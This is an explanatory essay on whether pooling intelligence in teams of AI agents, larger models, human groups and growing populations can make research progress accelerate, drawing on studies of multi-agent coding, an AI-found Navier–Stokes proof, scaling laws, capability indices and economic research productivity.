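Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a much more encouraging result in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*. They gave a manager agent and a team of "engineer" agents 16 code libraries to complete, then ran each library's own tests on the finished code. When they raised the maximum number of engineers from two to eight, the share of tests passed rose from 38.2 to 69.7 percent. The cost rose from $199 to $429, or roughly $5 to $6 per percentage point. The whole set took about 13 hours regardless of team size.

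The main innovation was a way to stop the engineers from spoiling one another's work. Teams of coding agents usually give each member a separate copy of the code and merge the copies at the end. By then, two agents may have built large pieces of code on incompatible assumptions. Liu and colleagues had all the engineers work on the same copy, with a version number for each file. When an engineer tries to save a change, the system checks whether anyone has since altered a file that this engineer has read. If so, it rejects the change and shows the engineer the new version. The engineers also leave comments explaining what each part of the code is for.

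With four engineers, this method passed 46.2 percent of the tests, compared with 24.6 percent for four engineers with separate copies. Both setups used the same number of agents, so the comparison is good evidence that the method of coordination matters. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls such methods "parallelization technology", and this technology limits how much research effort can be useful at one time.

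The comparison across team sizes is harder to interpret because larger teams could take more steps. Each engineer was allowed 80 steps per assignment, so eight engineers could take 640 steps in the first round alone, while the single agent in the study had 100 steps in total. Kim, Gu and colleagues held the total number of steps constant, so adding an agent left fewer steps for the others. Their experiments show whether a team accomplishes more than a single agent with the same number of steps. Liu and colleagues show that a team can make use of more steps, but not that a single agent with 640 steps would have done worse.

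The tasks also differed. A large library has many files that different agents can write at the same time, and automatic tests show which files still need work. The software problems in the other study were individual bugs, which offer less work to divide. Almost all the improvement from four to eight engineers came from two large libraries with thousands of tests. With every library weighted equally, the score rose by 12 points from two to four engineers but by only 3.8 points from four to eight.

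A single agent was also cheaper, at $3.2 per point. With two of the three models in the study, the four-engineer team passed more tests in total than a single agent but had a lower average score per library. The team did better on big projects and worse on many of the others.

Other attempts to build large programs with agents have struggled when the parts depend on one another. At Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, a swarm of agents built a web browser from scratch. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". A LessWrong post, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, reports that in Anthropic's tests, agents searching for security vulnerabilities hardly needed one another's work, and coordination became much harder when agents did.

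The software study is relevant to the duplication parameter λ from the growth equation despite its unequal budgets, because more efficient AI software would also add agents that each have a full allowance of steps. The manager did not always use every engineer available, so this estimate of λ uses the average number at work, which rose from 2.0 to 6.4. That 3.2-fold increase came with a 1.8-fold increase in tests passed in the same time, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. The estimate is very rough, because passing tests is not research and the score cannot go above 100 percent.

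### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI has the largest team of AI agents to have produced a major result. In September 2026 the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed of a smooth flow in three dimensions could grow without limit within a finite time, or "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts it. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, even if the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it. They then had the proof checked by computer in the formal language Lean.

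OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives this account of the work:

- On September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model far more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and those within a group could exchange messages.
- Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
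- Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force.
- OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.
- Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.
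- On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents that had received this guidance found the solution. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. A group of 10,000 agents has about 50 million possible pairs, so if each message went to a single agent, at most about 5 percent of those pairs ever communicated directly.

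OpenAI has not disclosed the cost. In the blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called the work a "very expensive process", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

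The number of agents clearly contributed to the speed. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. One agent producing text at the same rate would need that long to write as much, but it might have needed to write less because it wouldn't have had to update other agents or repeat their work.

We don't know whether the problem needed so many agents, because OpenAI has not published results for the same model in groups of different sizes, or for a single agent with the same number of tokens. Comparing the Euler and Navier–Stokes results can't settle this either. The Navier–Stokes problem was harder, but the agents working on it had a better model for part of the time, help from staff, and the solution to the Euler problem.

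Some of the ideas may also have come from people. Scientific American credits earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also spent almost a year using AI to work on related problems, and had shown that the Euler equations can blow up under an outside force. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, but its Euler proof did not. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted the method after learning of the pair's progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

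At the very least, the rumors encouraged OpenAI to try, because spending millions on a problem is much easier to justify when a solution seems within reach.

A good test would run one unchanging model on many unsolved problems, in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, with the same total number of tokens for each group. If the larger groups solved problems that the smaller ones could not, that would be because of how the agents were organized. If they solved the same problems sooner, organizing agents into groups would mainly save time.

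### Speed and difficulty

The writer Ramez Naam expects the second outcome. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that more agents are useful for solving many problems faster but much less useful for solving harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He also thinks the present feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

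Naam contrasts these measurements with models that predict an intelligence explosion, where research effort enters the growth equation as a power, L^λ, which never levels off. With λ = 0.5, a billion agents would make progress about 32,000 times as fast as one agent. If the gains stop after 100 agents, the other 999,999,900 add nothing. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the results. Extrapolating from small teams to a billion agents is speculative, whether or not the curve levels off.

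The software study fits his view fairly well. The larger teams got more done in the same 13 hours, but their costs rose along with their results. The financial analysis results fit less well, because teams gave better answers with the same maximum number of steps. But those tasks were at the level of a junior analyst, and they were difficult mostly because there was a lot of material to cover.

The Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence against Naam than it first seems, even though few problems are harder. It does show that speed and ability are difficult to separate. If a search takes one agent a century, the problem is practically out of that agent's reach, but 10,000 agents can finish it in four days. Adding agents works if the solution consists of steps that the model can find with enough tries, but not if it depends on an idea that the model has practically no chance of producing, as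 with the ten FrontierMath problems on which GPT-5 failed 100 more times. The Navier–Stokes agents used a method similar to one that people were already pursuing, so their success is little evidence of whether large numbers of agents can make up for a missing idea.

Even if Naam is right, an acceleration might require little more than speed. If AI research consists mainly of writing code, running experiments and trying many moderately good ideas, then agents that do these things faster provide the input required by the growth equation, up to the limit set by serial work. Naam's argument is much stronger if progress depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs. He calls whether teams of agents can make such breakthroughs "the harder question".

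### Training agents to cooperate

Most of the teams in these experiments consisted of models that were prompted, rather than trained, to cooperate. People who had always worked alone would also do badly if they were given only a page of instructions about teamwork. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that companies would stop prescribing fixed roles and instead train models to decide how many helpers to use and what to tell them. If training reduces the overhead of cooperation, performance could peak at team sizes larger than the four or eight agents that researchers have found.

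Moonshot, a Chinese company, has taken a step in this direction with its model Kimi K2.5. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes how Moonshot used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to teach the coordinating agent to create helpers and assign them tasks. Moonshot did not train the helpers along with it. The swarm returned results up to 4.5 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that is the most that any number of agents could achieve on a job if 22 percent of it must be done in sequence. Because this is a gain in speed, it does not affect Naam's main claim.

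OpenAI does not say in its description of the swarm whether it trained the agents to work together. Comparing trained and untrained teams on problems that single agents cannot solve would be more informative than testing either kind of team alone. The comparison would also matter for the improvement claim, because a team that learns from its own successes and failures could get better at teamwork with each round of training.

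Training agents to cooperate also assumes that they share a goal, or at least work for the same people. Agents that serve different users may interfere with one another. For example, if each user's agent tries to claim the same scarce computing time, the users together could end up worse off than if a single agent divided it among them. Many capable agents therefore do not necessarily form a capable group, and an economy full of personal assistants could waste part of what each one adds.

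## Making a single AI system larger

Developers can also pool resources inside one model by training it with more computing power, more data and more artificial neurons. This avoids the need to pass messages between models or count their votes. The gains are regular enough to forecast, but each one takes far more resources than the last.

### Scaling laws

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score these predictions. For each position in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these numbers is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent,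 and a loss of 0 would mean perfect prediction.

A scaling law describes how the loss falls as training grows. For computing power C, it usually has the form

loss = E + kC^(−α)

where E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss is the reducible error, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. Data and model size have similar laws of their own, and increasing only one of the three soon brings little.

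With α = 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). The next tenfold increase removes about 11 percent of what is left. Halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

That exponent comes from the first well-known scaling laws for language models, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 using a formula with no floor. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training data. Their formula includes a floor and implies an exponent of about 0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30 percent of the reducible error, and halving that error takes only about 90 times the compute. The two results are closer than they look, because subtracting a floor leaves a smaller error, so the same reduction is a larger percentage of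 it.

AI companies do not publish scaling exponents for their current models. The closest available data are the losses of 13 OpenAI models, which the company's chief scientist released in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen seven times as fast. But the series gives dates and not amounts of compute, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is increasing compute faster on the same scaling curve or has found a better curve.

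### Progress bought with growing inputs

If steady gains require exponentially growing inputs, companies may simply be buying progress. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes this argument against the intelligence explosion. It argues that each improvement should have become cheaper as models took over the work of improving themselves, but the cost has risen, and people still control the necessary money and hardware.

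The paper supports this with two charts, but both are weak evidence. The first shows the loss falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, without the sudden bend that an explosion should cause. El Louadi calculated this line by putting the growth of training compute into Kaplan's 2020 formula instead of plotting measured losses, and steady growth put into a power law always gives a smooth line. OpenAI's measured losses bent about three months after the paper appeared, although a surge in compute could explain that.

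The second chart compares research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. By then scores had little room left to rise. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent by answering correctly. Even a large breakthrough could not have kept adding 16 points a year. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent and GPT-4.1, two years later, scored 90.2, a gain of only 3.8 points that closed more than half of the gap to 93 percent.

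The argument doesn't need the charts, because scaling laws already imply rising costs. Its weaker step is the assumption that an explosion would make improvements cheaper. In the accelerating example from the growth equation, where λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, each doubling of software efficiency needs about 74 percent more research effort than the one before to keep up the same pace. But each doubling also supplies 100 percent more automated effort, so progress speeds up even though each doubling takes more effort than the last.

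Rising costs therefore count against an explosion only if the extra effort has to come from outside. So far most of it has, so El Louadi's argument is stronger on this point. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the staff of leading AI companies grows two- to threefold. Revenue from AI helps pay for both, but people still have to build the chips and do much of the research.

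### Three measures of the same progress

Whether the returns look poor also depends on how researchers measure them. Besides loss, they mostly use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon.

The ECI merges many benchmarks with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the basic formula for a related mathematics index. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

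1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results, so models need not all take the same tests. If a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. One more unit of ability raises this to 73 percent, a second to 88 and a third to 95. Scores on any one test therefore flatten out even when ability rises steadily, and harder tests have to register the later gains.

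Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point and unit size are conventions, as they are for Elo ratings in chess, so a model that scores 150 is not 15 percent more able than one that scores 130.

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to how the models' success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, reports a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A skilled person would need that long to do such a task, but the model may take much less time, and it fails about half of tasks of that length.

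*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the doubling time of METR's time horizon as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts it at about three and a half months for the most recent models it covers.

The table compares the three measures between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The first and last rows apply the trends above to those 14 months.

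| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | down about 0.025, or 3% |
| ECI | up 20 points |
| Time horizon | about 9 times as long |

A small increase in an agent's accuracy per step can let it complete much longer tasks, because a long task has many steps that can go wrong. Suppose one wrong step ruins a task. An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If its accuracy rises to 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of finishing a task of 693 steps, which is ten times as long.

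Enormous sums seem to buy very little when progress is measured by the loss, but the time horizon shows rapid growth. The time horizon is closer to what employers and researchers care about, but its growth doesn't refute El Louadi, because a company could also have bought a ninefold increase with hardware. Epoch AI examined four capability measures in April 2026 and found that progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, but not on a set of machine-learning tasks with few attempts and no outside tools.

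### What prediction error leaves out

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to propose that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He considers the loss an excellent research tool, but says it covers only pretraining and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

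Kaplan compared the losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI relies heavily on private benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with those on the public index. These figures are for OpenAI's models, as reported in a Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
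| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

Companies can also change the loss without changing what a model can do, for example by adjusting the mix of training data. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. OpenAI and Anthropic also each use their own code as the test text, so a loss of 0.9 at one isn't equivalent to 0.9 at the other.

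In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress happens without a fall in the loss. Among models with the same loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points for each later year of release. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half the progress happened without any fall in the loss. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies directly to the leading companies' private models.

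Improving a model while its loss stays constant also takes compute. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of it, and reasoning models use more to answer each question. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is therefore evidence against using loss to measure capability, but not against the claim that companies got the improvement by spending more on compute.

### Gains from hardware and gains from algorithms

AI systems improve through more compute and better algorithms, and researchers have to separate the two to measure how much each contributes. More compute requires more chips, which need factories and electricity. Better algorithms let the same chips accomplish more, and a company can install them on every machine it already has, so only better algorithms can feed back into AI research without new hardware.

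Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. If it drops to a third in a year, the gain is threefold, and the company is as well off as if it had tripled its chips. Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli collect these estimates:

| Compute needed for | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5 times |
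| Pretraining, a separate estimate | 3 times |
| Pretraining to the level of GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times |
| Running a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times |
| The whole process of building a model | 3.5 or 10 times |

The gap between these estimates grows quickly as the gains compound. After three years, a gain of 1.5 times a year makes the same hardware 3.4 times as effective, while a gain of 10 times a year makes it 1,000 times as effective. The estimates differ partly because some leave out reinforcement learning and other later stages, and partly because outsiders have only rough estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024. Tadepalli's pooled estimate is about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. This range is the largest single source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's estimate of whether the feedback can sustain itself.

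The gap between small and frontier models matters for feedback because part of the apparent algorithmic progress at the frontier depends on having more hardware every year. Some algorithms give their full benefit only in very large training runs, so a company that stopped buying chips might find its rate of algorithmic progress falling toward the lower figure.

For capability itself, Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizon and compute for the rest. By that split, El Louadi is right about somewhat more than half of recent progress. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips, the time horizon would double about every nine months, compared with a little over four months now. Tadepalli allows for an algorithmic share of 31 to 71 percent, which would put the doubling time between 6 and 14 months.

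Even this slower growth is not yet evidence that AI is improving itself. Companies were hiring rapidly throughout the period, so much of the algorithmic progress also came from spending on researchers' salaries and the compute for their experiments.

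## Human groups, science and economic growth

People have pooled their intelligence for far longer than machines have, so human history contains many more rounds of improvement than any experiment with AI. Experiments on small groups show when working together helps. Whole societies offer a better test of whether improvement accelerates, because world population growth sped up for thousands of years.

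### Collective intelligence in small groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this with a general intelligence factor called g. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris et al., 2010) tested whether the same pattern appears in groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three people solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made joint moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, called c, accounted for 43 percent of the variance in scores, while the next factor accounted for 18 percent. A group's c score also predicted how well it then played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. In a second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, c accounted for 44 percent of the variance.

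Over both studies, c correlated surprisingly weakly with the members' own intelligence, at 0.15 for their average and 0.19 for the smartest member. Groups whose members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes had a higher c, and groups where a few people did most of the talking had a lower one.

These results don't settle the pooling claim, because c compares groups with one another, and even the group with the highest c might do worse than its smartest member working alone. Woolley and colleagues also suggest that a group's intelligence should be much easier to raise than a person's, for example with better tools for collaboration. That would matter for the improvement claim, but they did not test whether a group could raise its own c and then use the gain to raise it further.

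Researchers also disagree about whether c exists. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for it. The way members worked together predicted c better than their individual skill did. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 studies came from the same research team, and that most published studies that used other tests had conflicting results. In a review of 14 studies, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt to reproduce the factor succeeded if Woolley or her co-authors took part, and failed at least partly if they did not.

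How much the members' own abilities contribute is just as uncertain. In experiments by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. The 2024 study found that two factors described its 29 groups better than one. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) divides c into memory, attention and reasoning. Some groups clearly work together better than others, but it is doubtful that this is a general ability separate from the abilities of their members.

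### People working with AI

Studies of people who work with AI do test the pooling claim by comparing the combination with the better of its two members. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that each measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores (and is unrelated to the g of intelligence tests). On average, the combination beat the person alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23.

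The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. If the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. If the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

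In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, while people who are worse overrule it at the wrong times.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of those experiments used simple classifiers and predate today's language models. The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. This yielded 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again beat the person alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage,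 so the agents may have introduced errors that nobody caught.

In the newer studies, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. There are also individual successes. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model and a standard optimization algorithm. These three-way combinations scored about 10 percent higher than the better of two alternatives, a person with the algorithm and a language model with the algorithm.

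If the same pattern holds in AI research, people who insist on making every decision will eventually hold the work back. But the 2024 analysis covers only tasks that a person and an AI could each do alone. Much research is not like that, and may be possible only if a person and an AI work together.

### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law. There are three main reasons for this: newcomers have to be taught about the project by people who would otherwise be finishing it, communication takes up more time, and some tasks can't be split. The last two also apply to teams of AI agents.

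Suppose five programmers have five weeks of work left, or 25 person-weeks, and their manager hires three more. For the first four weeks, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up half of one experienced programmer's time. The team therefore completes 14 person-weeks of work in that time instead of 20. The eight people then need another 1.4 weeks to do the remaining 11 person-weeks, so the project takes 5.4 weeks instead of five.

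With 20 weeks of work left, the same three hires would bring the finish forward to about week 15, although the number of pairs of team members would rise from 10 to 28 and the time they spent talking would offset some of the gain. Brooks's law therefore depends on when people join as much as on team size. Brooks himself called the law an outrageous oversimplification.

### Large teams and large fields in science

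Science has moved toward larger teams for decades, which suggests that they have advantages. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, argued that they also have a cost. Their study covered more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and it used a disruption index to measure whether a work replaced earlier work or built on it. For a paper, the index is

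D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 20, then D is 0.4. A paper that makes its predecessors irrelevant scores close to 1, and one that people always cite along with its predecessors scores close to −1.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and adjusted for differences in subject matter.

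Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute this finding to the disruption index, D. Larger teams cite more references, and the longer a reference list is, the more likely a later paper is to cite something on it, which lowers D. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had equally long lists, disruption rose with team size. It also rose on a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. They also report that Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same decades.

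Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the new index labels almost everything important as disruptive. One of their examples is a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms soon after another team had made one from rubidium. Its score is −0.55 on the old index, as expected for a follow-up, but +0.61 on the new one. This happens because most papers have many obscure references, and a famous paper nearly always seems to replace an obscure one. Among papers with the same number of references, larger teams were still more likely to produce work that built strongly on earlier research.

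The dispute is unresolved, and it is more about what kind of work large teams do than how much. Ambitious projects also attract large teams, so neither index measures the effect of adding people to a given project.

The size of a field is more relevant to the duplication parameter λ, which describes how progress responds to total research effort. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analyzed 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As fields grew, the same papers stayed at the top of the citation rankings and new papers became less likely to displace them. The share of highly disruptive papers fell from 8.8 percent in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.6 percent in fields with 100,000.

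| Papers a year | Share highly disruptive | Number highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

By these figures, a hundred times as many papers yielded about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. The first tenfold growth in papers roughly quadrupled the number of highly disruptive ones, while the second raised it by only two thirds. This estimate is crude because papers are a poor measure of effort and Chu and Evans used the disputed index. They argue that readers who face too many papers rely on the ones they already know. If so, some of the diminishing returns come from limited human attention, which might not constrain AI researchers to the same degree.

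Returns also diminish within teams. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) covers 1.5 million papers that responded to crises and finds that their impact rose roughly with the logarithm of team size. Going from 50 authors to 100 therefore added about as much as going from 5 to 10.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Diminishing returns to each additional researcher did not stop humanity as a whole from speeding up. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained why with a model that covers a million years. It combines two assumptions, which Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, puts in plain words:

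1. More people have more ideas. Everyone can use a good idea at the same time, so Kremer assumed that the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people.
2. Technology limits population. When a better plow raises incomes, more children survive, until the extra mouths bring income per person back to where it was.

By the second assumption, population grows in step with technology. By the first, technology grows in proportion to population. Writing P for population, the two together give

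dP/dt = kP²

This is the simple growth equation with an exponent of 2, so every doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before. Estimates of world population fit this pattern roughly:

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 2,500 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 570 years |
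| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 140 years |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.73% | 94 years |
| 1950–1998 | 2,500 to 6,000 | 1.8% | 38 years |

The first thousand years AD are a clear exception. The growth rate also rose less than proportionally to population. Between the first and last rows, the typical population grew about 270-fold and the growth rate about 65-fold. The oldest figures are little better than educated guesses. Even so, a 65-fold rise in the growth rate is very different from exponential growth, in which the rate would stay constant.

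A correlation between population and growth could have other causes, such as better institutions, so Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. The societies that started with larger populations went on to have faster technological change and population growth, as the model predicts. But there were only a few of these societies, and they differed in much besides population, including the plants and animals they could domesticate.

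If Kremer is right, this acceleration was self-sustaining, because better technology made it possible to feed more people, who in turn improved technology further. This is the best historical evidence that pooled intelligence can speed up its own growth.

### Why the acceleration ended

World population growth peaked at just over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. Kremer's second assumption, that better technology leads to more people, stopped being true. As countries grew richer, parents chose to have fewer children and spent more on each child's education, so better technology raised incomes without raising population.

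The doubling times would have stopped shrinking anyway. If every couple had eight children who all survived, the population would quadruple every generation, or every 25 to 30 years. It could double about every 13 to 15 years at best, no matter how good the technology was.

Since then the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population, because countries have sent more people to university and spent more on research. Yet income per person in the United States has continued to grow at roughly 2 percent a year, as it has since the 19th century.

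### More research for every improvement

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity fell in nearly every case they examined.

Their best-known example is the computer chip. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, for a total of 21 to 22 doublings. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, or 4.2 doublings. Since the growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its original level.

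The number of times a technology doubles when research effort doubles is called r, and the threshold for an intelligence explosion is an r of 1. Chips doubled 21.5 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, so r was about 5, and ideas were not becoming too hard to find for an explosion. Chip progress did not become explosive because better chips did not produce more chip researchers. Progress would have slowed if companies had stopped hiring.

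The estimate for the whole economy is much lower. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.5 doublings. Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labor and capital, only about tripled, which is 1.6 doublings. By the same calculation, r is about 0.35. At that value, growth would slow even if every doubling of productivity also doubled the number of researchers.

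The table shows how long each doubling would take compared with the one before, both when the number of researchers stays the same and when it doubles whenever the technology does. Both columns assume that λ is 1, meaning that adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive.

| Technology | r | Fixed number of researchers | Researchers double with the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5.2 | 14% longer | 43% shorter |
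| US productivity | 0.35 | 7 times as long | 3.6 times as long |

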